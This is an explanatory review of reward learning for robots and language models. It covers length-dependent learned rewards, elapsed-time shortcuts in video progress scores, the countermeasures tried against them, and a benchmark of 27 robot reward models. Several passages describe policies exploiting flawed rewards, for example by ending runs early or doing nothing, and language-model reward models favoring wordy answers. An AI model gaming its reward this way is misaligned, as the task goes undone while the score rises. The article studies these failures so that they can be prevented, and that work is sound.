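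The library therefore recommends testing such methods only on runs of fixed length, and by default it stops with an error if someone trains on runs of varying length. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had already taken this precaution in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their simulated robots kept going after a fall, with a penalty that the reward model had to learn from people's comparisons. They also hid lost lives and the end of each game from the agent in Atari games.

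Fixing episode length makes training slower, because the robot spends many steps in situations it can no longer affect. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) shows how useful early endings can be. Its agents can take a "Done" action to declare the task finished. On three tasks, agents succeeded at least 99% of the time when this action ended the run, but only 63.8%, 47.3% and 15.9% of the time when it did not. The paper attributes part of the benefit to richer data, since the agent fits more runs into the same number of steps.

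### Rankings in which better runs are longer

A reward learned from preference labels can also depend on episode length. Suppose the better run in every labeled pair is 500 steps longer. A reward of 0.01 per step, whatever the robot does, gives the better run a total 5 higher, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.993. The reward for redness in the box example fit its labels equally well. If the better runs are instead 500 steps shorter, a reward of −0.01 per step fits just as well, and the policy can exploit it by ending its runs early by any available means.

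*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) tests for this in Atari games. Its method, Bayesian REX, starts with 12 ranked recordings of mediocre play, draws many reward functions that fit the ranking, and averages their predictions. In the shooting game Beam Rider, both the predictions and the length of the games rose with the true score across four policies of increasing skill. The researchers therefore added a policy that does nothing. It scores no points, but its game lasts 99,994 steps, until the emulator times out. The last column of the table shows the predicted total divided by the number of steps.

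| Game | Policy | True score | Steps | Predicted total | Predicted reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Most skilled of the four | 2,587 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 0.0194 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | 0.0010 |
| Seaquest | Most skilled of the four | 888 | 2,265 | 55.8 | 0.0246 |
| Seaquest | Does nothing | 0 | 99,994 | 2,471.6 | 0.0247 |

In both Beam Rider and Seaquest, doing nothing has the higher predicted total. Dividing the total by episode length corrects this in Beam Rider, where the learned reward per step is 19 times higher for the skilled policy. It doesn't help in Seaquest, where the reward per step is between 0.022 and 0.025 for all four trained policies and for doing nothing, so the reward had learned little besides length. The researchers fixed the Seaquest reward by adding one 3,000-step recording of doing nothing, ranked below the other recordings.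 This lowered the predicted total for doing nothing to −321.7, below all four trained policies.

Averaging has a different problem in Space Invaders. One of the researchers recorded two games, one spent hiding behind a barrier, which lasted 938 steps and scored 0, and one spent shooting only the aliens in two columns, which lasted 728 steps and scored 315. The predicted total reward was 83.0 for hiding and 56.2 for shooting. After dividing by length, hiding still has the higher average, at 0.088 per step against 0.077.

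Cutting both games to their first 600 steps reverses the order, with 32.4 for hiding and 34.6 for shooting. In both games, the learned reward per step was almost three times higher after step 600 than before it, so a longer game had a higher average as well as a higher total. These figures don't show whether the reward depended on elapsed time or on something else that changes late in a game, such as the number of aliens left.

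### Equal clips and averages

A common precaution is to compare clips of equal length, so that the number of steps cannot explain why one is better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses 50-step clips of simulated robot runs for training, and Christiano and colleagues show people clips that last one to two seconds.

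Comparing clips of equal length leaves the constant c undetermined, because adding c to the reward at every step raises both totals by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues point this out and shift their rewards to average zero. Their runs had a fixed length, so any other constant shift would have led to the same best policy, but the choice would matter if runs could end early.

Dividing each run's total reward by its length during fitting also leaves the constant in the reward undetermined, because adding a constant to every step's reward raises every run's average equally. If the policy then trains on the sum, its runs may become long or short depending on the constant the network happened to learn.

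Training the policy on the average as well would avoid this, but it causes problems when length is part of the task. A robot that hops well for 20 steps and then falls has the same average as one that hops well for 1,000. Averaging also dilutes single events. A 1-point penalty for dropping a cup is 0.02 per step in a 50-step run but 0.002 in a 500-step run, so a robot could shrink the penalty by standing idle afterward. Dividing by length is safer when the difference in length comes only from the recording, such as a different frame rate.

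### Longer answers from language models

Language models also control the length of their output, but a reward model typically scores the finished answer once, so longer answers do not get more reward just for having more steps. Longer answers can still score higher if the answers annotators prefer tend to be longer.

Singhal and colleagues drew attention to this in 2023. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the problem as reward models giving long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on school math problems, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. An older model favored wordy answers, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalize them. The paper accepts scores that depend on length, as long as wordiness doesn't make a wrong answer score higher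 than a right one.

Developers often correct the bias with a length penalty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes DAPO, which penalizes answers beyond a set length in proportion to the excess, and LEASH, which strengthens its penalty when answers exceed a target and relaxes it when they are shorter. But in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), subtracting a length penalty from the reward and adding a length term to the training loss each shortened answers only to a limited extent.

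A penalty also requires someone to name the unwanted feature in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this by splitting the reward model's internal representation into two parts. One has to predict people's preferences, and the other absorbs attributes such as length. The reward depends only on the first part, and they report that this makes it less sensitive to length.

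## Why do rewards learned from video follow elapsed time?

A policy can exploit episode length because the rewards of single steps add up, but elapsed time can also affect the score of a single frame. A progress reward usually learns from successful videos in which frame t of T has the label t/T. A network can fit these labels by recognizing what the robot has achieved or by estimating how much of the video has passed. Estimating elapsed time works on successful videos, just as rewarding redness works when every large box is red.

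### Labels that cost nothing

Any video of a successful run comes with time labels that nobody has to add by hand. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on more than 7,000 hours of robot and human activity and took about 2.2 billion frame labels from timestamps. In *Grana* (2026), which studies reward models for long tasks, annotators who scored progress by hand needed 2.6 minutes per minute of video. At that rate, scoring 7,000 hours would take more than 18,000 hours.

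Time labels also have some theoretical justification. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) considers a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches the goal. The best possible total reward from a state n steps from the goal is −n. If the demonstrator takes the shortest route, n is the number of frames left in the video, and t/T expresses the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument requires an optimal demonstrator, but people who steer robot arms hesitate, miss and try again. It also requires actions with deterministic outcomes and images that fully identify the state, and it covers only states that occur in successful runs.

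Many recordings continue after the task is done, so they need some cleaning. To train Robometer, Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each data source and marked when the task was complete. They then set one cutoff per source, typically at 80 to 95% of a recording's length, and labeled every later frame as finished. This took about two minutes per source. Where the endings varied too much for a single cutoff, they dropped the time labels and used the recordings only for comparisons between runs.

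### Fitting the labels without the images

Suppose a model receives eight frames sampled evenly from a whole video, and the labels rise linearly from 0 at the first frame to 1 at the last. The labels are then 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1 for every video, so a network can reach zero loss by always outputting these eight numbers, without using the images.

If the robot drops the cup at the fourth frame and never picks it up, the scores still climb to 1. Their value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between the scores and the order of the frames, is 1, the maximum. But every video ends with the same score, so this reward cannot rank a success above a failure, and a policy trained on it gets the same reward whatever it does.

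Training on a random part of each video removes this exact solution, because the last frame no longer always has the label 1. Liang and colleagues do this when training Robometer, choosing a random start and end and sampling eight evenly spaced frames between them. But evenly spaced frames have evenly spaced labels. If a clip runs from 20% to 90% of a video, the labels are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and so on up to 0.9. A network that gets the first two from the images can get the other six by adding 0.1 each time.

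During a pause, elapsed time can predict the label better than the image does. In a 100-frame video, for example, the arm might hold a cup still from frame 40 to frame 60 while the operator hesitates. The 21 images are identical, but their labels run from 0.40 to 0.60. A model that receives only the current image has to give them all the same score, and the best choice, 0.50, is wrong by up to 0.10. A model that also receives the earlier frames can lower its loss by raising the score while nothing moves.

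The pause even changes the labels of frames before it. Without the pause, the video would have 80 frames, and frame 20 would have the label 0.25 instead of 0.20. The two videos are identical up to that point, so no model could tell from the images which label is right.

Identical images can have different labels even if the robot never stops. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a robot's hand looks the same when it reaches out to open a drawer as when it withdraws after putting an object inside. The first image is four steps from the end and the second is one step from it, so a model that receives single images learns to predict the average, 2.5. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a window of recent frames, which would separate the two cases. But a model that receives a sequence of frames can also count them, so it can learn the elapsed-time shortcut.

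### From goal images to frame distances

Researchers have tried several ways to learn a reward from the order of video frames. VIP (2022) learns an image representation in which the distance to a goal image measures the remaining progress. This distance can penalize necessary detours, such as backing away from an object to get a better grip. A reward trained on time labels can credit such a detour, but Liang and colleagues point out in their survey of robot reward models that it may do so whether or not the detour helps with the task.

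Rank2Reward (2024) applies the Bradley–Terry model to frames instead of whole runs, and learns which of two frames comes later. It needs no goal image, but still assumes that later frames are better. GVL (2024) uses a vision-language model, a network pretrained on images and text, without training it further. It shuffles the frames of a video and prompts the model to estimate how complete the task is in each, so the model cannot just output rising numbers. Liu and colleagues found GVL's estimates too inconsistent to build good rewards from.

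TimeRewarder, first posted in 2025, predicts the signed distance between two frames u and v of the same video:

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1}$$

In a video of 101 frames, the distance from frame 20 to frame 50 is 0.3, and the distance back is −0.3. Training presents pairs in both orders, so a network that always outputs a positive number has a high loss. The network receives no frame numbers. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is the predicted distance from the previous image to the current one, which should be negative when the robot undoes its work.

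Liu and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks with 100 expert videos each. Policies reached nearly perfect success on nine of them within 200,000 steps of practice, and did better overall than policies trained on the simulator's hand-written reward. The policies also received a success signal from the simulator, so they did not depend on the learned reward alone.

SARM (2025) divides a long task into stages and predicts both the current stage and the progress within it, so a long pause while grasping distorts only the labels for that stage. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, the weak point of such methods is recognizing the stage, because an error there also corrupts the estimate of progress within it. If the labels within a stage still come from time, the learned reward can still follow elapsed time within that stage.

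### Three shortcuts and their countermeasures in RynnValue

RynnValue, released in September 2026, takes an instruction and eight frames and predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete. Each frame is followed by a group of blank input slots, called value tokens, where the network computes its estimate for that frame. Huang and colleagues identify three ways such a model can fit timestamps without interpreting the images, and change the training to block each one.

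If the frames are 2 seconds apart and the last one shows the finished task, the labels are 14, 12, 10 and so on down to 0. The network can easily learn this constant step instead of judging progress from the images. Huang and colleagues therefore sample frames at irregular times, so that the labels might be 14, 13, 9, 8, 4, 3, 1 and 0. The network then has to estimate from the images how far the task has moved on between frames.

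When frames are in chronological order, later ones always have less time remaining, even if the gaps are irregular, so the network could rely on a frame's position in the sequence. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues shuffle the frames in half of the training sequences. The other half mostly run forward but have a 30% chance of going backward at each step. The network also has to predict the signed time between neighboring frames. For example, if a frame with 4 seconds remaining comes just before one with 13 seconds remaining, the right answer is −9 seconds.

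**Extrapolation from earlier outputs.** The network used here is a transformer, which computes each part of its output by drawing on other parts of the sequence through a mechanism called attention. If the value tokens for the fourth frame can draw on those for the first three, which hold estimates of 14, 12 and 10, the network can produce 8 without using the fourth image. The resulting curve is smooth and doesn't react when the robot fails. During training, Huang and colleagues block attention between the value tokens of different frames. They also stop later images from drawing on earlier value tokens, because that would leak the same information indirectly.

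To measure the effect of each change, they trained versions of the model without it. The test, from Robometer's developers, contains failed, partly successful and successful runs of the same tasks, recorded in six settings absent from the training data. The measure is Kendall's tau-a, the number of pairs of runs that the model ranks correctly minus the number it ranks wrongly, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. The last column converts it to the share of pairs ranked correctly, assuming no ties.

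| Version of RynnValue | Kendall's tau-a | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.704 | 85% |
| Attention between value tokens allowed in training | 0.611 | 81% |
| Evenly spaced frames | 0.207 | 60% |
| Frames never shuffled | 0.159 | 58% |

If either shuffling or irregular sampling is removed, the model is only a little better than guessing. Neither measure can replace the other, because irregular sampling leaves the order of the frames as a cue, and shuffling half of the sequences evidently does not stop the network from using regular gaps. Removing other parts of the training lowered the score less, to 0.578 without the signed time between frames and 0.622 without the additional training on video descriptions and judgments of success.

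Huang and colleagues argue that existing rewards do badly because they use the normalized label t/T, and that seconds are better because they mean the same thing in every video. But their results suggest that the unit matters much less than the sampling. When they replaced seconds with normalized progress and kept the other changes, the score fell only from 0.704 to 0.667. Liang and colleagues also point out in their survey that a slow demonstrator has more time left than a fast one in the same situation. If one person takes 40 seconds for a task and another takes 20, the same halfway image is labeled 20 in one video and 10 in the other.

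The test is a limited measure of the elapsed-time shortcut. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks runs by the score of the final frame, so it doesn't show whether the score falls when something goes wrong. If the model's language output indicates that a video doesn't match the instruction, a score of −100 replaces its estimate, so part of the ranking comes from a separate judgment. The six settings count equally in the average, though some have only 24 to 36 runs.

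Huang and colleagues block attention to earlier values only in training. When they also blocked it during the test, the full model's score fell from 0.704 to 0.646. Their explanation is that a network that learned to estimate each value from images can use its earlier estimates as context, whereas a network that had access to earlier values throughout training can learn to rely on them.

### Teaching the score to fall

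The labels on RynnValue's shuffled frames go up and down, but most progress rewards are learned from successful videos in which the label only rises. Their training data therefore has no examples of lost progress. Researchers have added such examples in four main ways: playing videos backward, comparing whole runs, labeling failed runs and marking mistakes.

**Rewound videos.** *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) plays a successful video up to a random frame and then plays some of it backward. For example, it might play the first 60 frames of a 100-frame video and then go back to frame 40. The label rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40, even though the last image is the 80th in the sequence, so a network that counts images predicts the wrong label. If the video shows a robot picking up a cup, the rewound part looks roughly as if the robot had put the cup back or dropped it.

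Zhang and colleagues also limited the position information the network receives. A transformer usually needs a code on each frame to mark its place in the sequence. Without any code, the network could not distinguish pushing from pulling, which contain the same images in opposite orders. But if every frame has a code, the network can "cheat", as they put it, by predicting progress from the code. They therefore add a code only to the first frame.

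The table compares three versions on 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training data. The middle column is the rank correlation between the score and time in successful demonstrations. The last column shows how well the reward ranked three groups of runs from policies in training: failures, near-successes and successes.

| Version of ReWiND | Agreement with time order | Ranking of runs by quality |
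|---|---|---|
| Position code on the first frame only | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Adding the position codes made the reward agree better with time order but rank runs less accurately. Choosing between the two versions by their scores on successful demonstrations would have picked the one with the worse ranking. The difference in ranking is modest, equivalent to swapping two neighboring groups in about four more cases across the 17 tasks. Dropping the rewound videos hurt the ranking more than twice as much.

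The full method's reward also trained useful policies. On eight new simulated tasks, these policies reached a typical success rate of 79%, while policies trained only on a bonus for success stayed near zero. ReWiND uses the same bonus, so the improvement must have come from its progress score. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%.

Since t/T means little for a failed run, Liang and colleagues also train Robometer on comparisons between runs. They pair a successful run with a failed one, a run that follows the instruction with a run of a different task, and a normal video with a rewound one. They reduce each run to eight frames so that the model cannot use length to tell which is better.

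The comparison affects the progress score only indirectly. A separate output of the network predicts which run is better, and failed runs provide labels only for that output, except in a few datasets that grade partial success. The progress score benefits because both outputs use the same internal representation. To predict that a run with a dropped cup is worse, the network has to represent the drop, and the progress output can then use that information.

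Robometer had an average tau-a of 0.292 across its six test settings when trained only on progress labels. Adding comparisons without any failed recordings raised the average to 0.507. Adding the failed recordings raised it to 0.655, though some of the paper's tables give 0.643. In one setting, the version trained only on progress followed time more closely than the full model (VOC of 0.964 against 0.916) but ranked runs much worse (tau-a of 0.533 against 0.867).

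RynnValue with normalized labels scored 0.667 without any comparisons, so comparisons aren't the only way to improve on plain time labels. The two models also differ in size and training data, so their scores don't show which method is better.

**Labels for failed runs.** Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, give failed runs a label of their own. The model predicts a cost, so lower is better:

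$$G_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{T-t}{T} & \text{if the run succeeds} \\[2mm] \dfrac{T-t}{T} + 1 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

At any fraction of the way through, the cost label of a failed run is exactly 1 higher than that of a successful one. Within each run, the label still falls smoothly with elapsed time, from nearly 2 to 1 in a failed run and from nearly 1 to 0 in a successful one, so it doesn't show when the robot made its mistake.

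The model can still learn to react to mistakes, because it has to make its prediction before the run's outcome is known. Its best prediction is the remaining fraction of the run plus the probability of failure. Suppose the robot is halfway through, and 20% of runs that look like this one fail. The best prediction is then 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the robot drops the object and 90% of such runs fail, the best prediction rises to 1.4. A mistake that the robot usually corrects hardly changes the probability of failure, so training on these labels does little to make the model react to it.

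Lv and colleagues compared ViVa with an earlier model that they trained in the same pipeline. They marked errors in 50 new recordings of each task and counted how often the score moved in the right direction. A score moving at random would be right about half the time. When the robot packed a box, ViVa was right for 61% of errors and the earlier model for 51%, even though the earlier model's score correlated better with overall progress (0.946 against 0.868). When the robot tidied a paper roll, the figures were 78% and 67%.

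For shirt folding, the rates were 100% and 50%. These probably rest on very few errors, because every rate Lv and colleagues report for this task is 0, 50 or 100%. They attribute ViVa's advantage mostly to its network, which started as a video generator and also predicts the robot's future joint positions. Without video pretraining, ViVa's rate for the box fell to 52%. So labeling failed runs is not enough to produce a score that reacts to errors.

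Many successful recordings contain mistakes that the operator corrected, such as a grasp that slipped. If each frame is labeled with the fraction of the recording that has elapsed (t/T), the score rises even during these mistakes. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask annotators to mark only the moment when the correction begins, which is easier to agree on than the start of the mistake or the end of the recovery. Their method, ReTVL, trains the score to be lower around the marked moment than shortly before or after it. The loss for each pair of frames has the same form as in the Bradley–Terry model, and pairs close to the mark get more weight. Frames away from the marks keep their t/T labels.

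ReTVL was tested on four tasks with a real robot arm, using 30 annotated recordings of each task for training and 20 others for testing. RECAP-Value, one of the comparison models, learns from the number of steps left until success. The first row of the table shows the results that a score would get if it rose at a constant rate.

| Model | VOC on clean successes | State before the mistake scores above the retry | State after recovery scores above the retry |
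|---|---|---|---|
| Any score that rises steadily | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 0.086 | 0.828 |
| RECAP-Value | 0.985 | 0.296 | 0.854 |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 0.740 | 0.967 |

Robometer's results are close to those of the steadily rising score. Robometer gave the state before the mistake a higher score than the retry only 8.6% of the time. The comparison favors ReTVL, which learned from the same tasks and the same kind of annotation that the test uses. But it shows that a reward can have a VOC of 0.99 and still rarely score a retry below the state before the mistake.

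Qin and colleagues also used the scores to train policies that copy recorded actions, giving less weight to actions after which the predicted score rose little or fell. The average success rate over the four tasks, with 20 trials per task, was 41% when all actions counted equally, 63% with weights from RECAP-Value and 80% with weights from ReTVL.

In *Grana*, people who divided a video into subtasks and marked the stretches where the robot did badly needed 1.5 minutes per minute of video, compared with 2.6 minutes for scoring progress directly. Even the faster method takes far longer than reading a timestamp. Robometer did better on both of the study's measures of consistency when trained on labels from the subtask method than when trained on the original labels.

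### Real accidents do not run backward

The survey by Liang and colleagues objects to rewound videos because real accidents, such as dropping an object, unfold forward in time. When a video of a robot lifting a cup plays backward, the cup stays upright in the gripper and sinks to the table as fast as it rose. The gripper then opens and the arm backs away along its original path. When a robot drops a cup, the gripper opens in midair and the cup falls much faster, tips over and perhaps rolls away, while the arm may continue toward the shelf without it.

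A network could therefore learn to lower its score when an arm retraces its path, without learning anything about where the cup is. It would then be using the direction of motion as a shortcut instead of elapsed time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound sequences are physically impossible, and reply that these never occur when the robot practices, so their scores should do no harm. This is a good answer to the worry that odd training examples corrupt the reward, but it doesn't address whether the network will lower its score when a real cup falls.

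Rewinding helps to rank real failures below successes on real robots as well as in ReWiND's simulated tasks. When Liang and colleagues removed rewound videos from Robometer's training, its tau-a on real robots fell from 0.643 to 0.480, more than when they removed any other type of comparison. In one of their examples, Robometer's score drops sharply when the robot lets go of a marker. But rewinding was not enough to make ReWiND's much smaller network work on these robots. Even after training on Robometer's million trajectories, its tau-a was 0.014, no better than guessing.

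Rewound videos are also the only part of Robometer's training in which the progress label falls during a run, since failed runs are used mainly in comparisons. Qin and colleagues marked retries in which the operator had made a mistake, such as an imprecise grasp or a misaligned block. These mistakes happened forward in time and often changed the scene only slightly. Robometer's score dropped near only 44% of these retries, while ReTVL's dropped near 87%. Simulated accidents are closer to real ones than rewound videos are, because a simulator can make the gripper slip at any moment and label what happens next. But Liang and colleagues note in their survey that a model trained on simulated accidents can learn the artifacts of the simulated disturbance instead of the failure.

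## Do current robot reward models track success or time?

Each test in the previous section compared a handful of models, usually on data that one of their developers had collected. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues published a much broader comparison, the benchmark RRM-Bench-1K, with their survey of robot reward models. (This is not the Liang who led the work on Robometer.) They ran 27 reward models on the same 1,117 videos of real robots. Nineteen were specialized models, seven were general-purpose vision-language models given only a prompt, and one was a model that returns probabilities over fixed answers.

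### Videos in which a robot can lose credit

The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform where learned policies attempt standard tasks on real robots. They cover 52 tasks and five kinds of robot, with up to three cameras per run. The failures happened while the policies were acting on their own, and none were staged or made by playing a video backward.

Annotators split each task into units and marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each one. A program then turned these marks into a score over time, which drops if the robot undoes a placement that has to last. In one run, a robot told to put books back had already shelved a book when, 19.6 seconds in, it swept the book and the shelf off the table. Its score fell to 0, whereas a score that only added up finished actions would have ended at 0.25. The two kinds of score end at different values in over a third of the runs, and the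 first kind falls at least once in over half.

Liang and colleagues also grouped videos into four suites of *contrast pairs*. The two cases in each pair share a cue that usually accompanies success, but only one deserves credit.

| Suite | What the two cases share | What separates them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | Movements that look like the task | Whether the effect occurred | Wiping a table with an empty gripper |
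| Wrong object or destination | A clean grasp, transport and release | Whether the result matches the instruction | Putting a product in the wrong basket |
| Lost achievement | The robot met the goal at some point | Whether the goal still holds | Knocking over the shelf it had filled |
| Hidden view | The same run | Whether the camera shows the decisive moment | A wrist camera that faces the front of a drawer |

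The first three cases are rare in ordinary recordings, and a random sample would contain few of them.

### Three measures on ten frames

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and a camera takes one frame per second. The robot lifts the cup, loses its grip after frame 5, and by frame 10 has picked it up again but not reached the shelf. The table shows the true task state, a score that depends only on elapsed time, and a hypothetical learned score.

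| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task state | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Clock | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Learned score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

**VOC**, the correlation between the score and the order of the frames, is 1 for the clock and 0.66 for the learned score. The task state has a VOC of −0.04, so a perfect reward would rate very poorly on this run. Researchers avoid this problem by computing VOC only on successful runs, where time and task state mostly rise together.

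**Falling F1** measures how well a score detects setbacks. The task state falls in two of the nine steps between frames (5 to 6 and 6 to 7), stays flat in one, which the benchmark ignores, and rises in six. The learned score falls in two of the counted steps, 6 to 7 and 8 to 9, and only the former is a real setback. Its precision P, the share of predicted falls that are real, is therefore 1/2. Its recall R, the share of real falls that it catches, is also 1/2. Falling F1 combines the two:

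$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which gives 0.5 here. The clock never falls, so it catches no setbacks and its falling F1 is 0.

**Kendall's tau-a** compares only the final scores of runs, so it needs several runs of the same task. Suppose we add a run that ends with the cup on the shelf and a run in which the robot never touches the cup. If the learned score ends at 0.9 for the success, 0.7 for the run with the drop and 0.8 for the run without contact, it orders two of the three pairs correctly but wrongly places the run without contact above the run with the drop. Its tau-a is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The clock ends at 1 in every run, so all three pairs are tied and its tau-a is 0.

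### What the 27 models scored

Liang and colleagues included a clock of this kind as a control. Its VOC of 1.000 is higher than any model's, but its tau-a and falling F1 are both zero. The table shows results for selected models that received one camera view. Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut are specialized reward models from 2026. The last two are general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which received all the frames of a video in order.

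| Score | VOC | Tau-a | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.522 | 0.390 | 0.236 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

Even the best falling F1, 0.366, is low. Only 1,702 of the 17,381 counted steps are falls, so a score that fell at every step would have a precision of 0.098, a recall of 1 and a falling F1 of 0.18. Robometer and RynnValue have a slightly higher falling F1 than that, and RoboReward has a lower one.

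VOC is a poor predictor of falling F1. Liang and colleagues compared every pair among 18 specialized models, and in 52 of the 153 pairs, the model with the higher VOC had the lower falling F1. The two measures agreed more closely among the general-purpose models.

To test directly for reliance on time, the researchers correlated each model's score with elapsed time and with the task state on the 131 runs in which the task state fell at some point or ended short of completion. For 17 of the 27 models, the score correlated more strongly with time on most of these runs. This was true on 75% of the runs for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The difference between the two correlations was usually small, with a median of at most 0.05 for every model. Time and task state still rise together for much of an imperfect run, so a score that follows one will partly follow the other.

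RynnValue has a low VOC, as one might expect from a model trained on shuffled, irregularly spaced frames, but it is still not good at detecting setbacks. The smaller version, RynnValue-4B, caught 51% of the falls, but only 15% of the falls it predicted were real. The larger version ranks whole runs less well than Robometer on RRM-Bench-1K (0.390 against 0.473), which uses only the estimated time remaining. It did better than Robometer on Robometer's own test, where a separate judgment could override that estimate.

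The models missed falls in the task state in three ways. RoboReward, which grades a run from 1 to 5, left its output unchanged on 73% of the counted steps, because five grades are too coarse to register most changes. Most specialized models fluctuated, and the median one predicted a fall on a quarter of the steps where the task state rose. General-purpose models that received the whole video rarely predicted a fall. When GPT-6.1 Sol did, it was right 74% of the time, but it caught only 24% of the real falls. When it was shown only two neighboring frames at a time, it caught 36% of the real falls, but only 33% of the falls it predicted were real.

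The low scores may come partly from how the benchmark ran the models. Robometer and RynnValue received eight evenly spaced frames per video, and the researchers interpolated between the results. In a typical 15-second video, the frames are about two seconds apart, so they can miss a brief slip and recovery. Robometer's developers, Liang and colleagues, instead run it again for every new frame. Sparse sampling can't explain the failure of the general-purpose models, which received one frame per second.

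### Setbacks that look like progress

About half of the 1,702 falls mark the end of a failed attempt, and another 41% follow a drop or a botched release. General-purpose models detected drops noticeably more often than they predicted falls in general. They barely beat their overall rate on the 54 falls that follow a placement at the wrong destination, catching at most 6% of these when given whole videos. Specialized models caught more, but none caught over half.

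A dropped object is a visible setback, but a wrong placement looks like success unless the model compares the destination with the instruction. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and the score from Claude Opus 5.5 keeps rising to full progress. In another, the robot makes a watering motion over a plant without watering it, and the scores from six of the nine models that Liang and colleagues plotted stay the same or rise. Many scores therefore rise with motion that resembles the task, so time isn't the only misleading cue.

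Losing a completed goal had a clearer effect on the scores. Robometer's score fell at 55% of these losses, compared with about 15% of all counted steps, while RoboReward's fell at none of them. But there were only 66 such losses, from seven runs. When the robot swept the bookshelf off the table, the scores of five of the nine plotted models dropped to 0.05 or below. The score from VLAC-Cut, which has the highest falling F1 among the specialized models in the table, ended higher than it was before the sweep.

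When the camera did not show the relevant part of the scene, 24 of 26 models were less accurate at predicting whether the task state rose or fell. None of them could report that the evidence was insufficient. When given pairs of frames from 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still predicted progress on 55 to 99% of the steps. This is partly because the prompt allowed only two answers, closer to the goal or further from it.

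Extra cameras can supply missing visual information. On a subset of 205 clips, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 score for the falling class rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it received pairs of frames from three synchronized cameras. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a specialized model with a separate input slot for each camera, also improved.

### Good at picking the best run

A reward model's final score for a video is much more reliable than the second-by-second changes in that score. In 28 tasks, the recorded runs differed in how much of the task the robot completed. For each task, Liang and colleagues picked the run with the highest final score. It was the most complete run in 85% of the tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, against 44% for a random pick. TOPReward, which derives a score from the probability a vision-language model assigns to the task being done, did worse than a random pick,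 at 38%.

Final scores also work for filtering runs. All of the runs in Robometer's top-scoring tenth are complete successes, compared with 93% for RoboReward, 90% for RynnValue-8B and 47% for a random selection. RoboReward is one of the best filters despite having the lowest falling F1 among the specialized models, because filtering needs only a rough score for the finished run.

The researchers also looked at 34 failed runs in which the robot went through the motions without effect, or chose the wrong object or destination. They counted how many received a final score as high as that of a typical success at the same task. Flora-Rewarder scored 3% of them (one run) that high, Robometer 9%, and VLAC-Cut 50%. VLAC-Cut is the best of the specialized models at detecting falls, but its final score is a poor measure of whether a run succeeded.

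### How the scores compare with human judgments

People who watch a robot care about more than the end state. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models with human judgments from RoboArena, where evaluators at several sites run robot policies side by side and score each run from 0 to 100. The models were ReWiND, Dopamine, and GVL with GPT-5 as its vision-language model. For every pair of runs that the evaluators scored differently, the researchers checked whether each reward model ranked the two runs in the same order.

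On picking up and placing objects, the models' rankings matched people's on 72 to 77% of pairs. On tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, they matched on 52 to 62%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers scored each run by adding up its rewards over all frames, so run length may explain some of the disagreement.

Tian and colleagues describe two examples that show another cause. In the first, a robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and set it down without hitting the bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards. In the second, a robot poured nuts from a cup, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising as nuts spilled outside the plate. In both cases the robot was still advancing toward the end state while making a mistake that a person would mark down.

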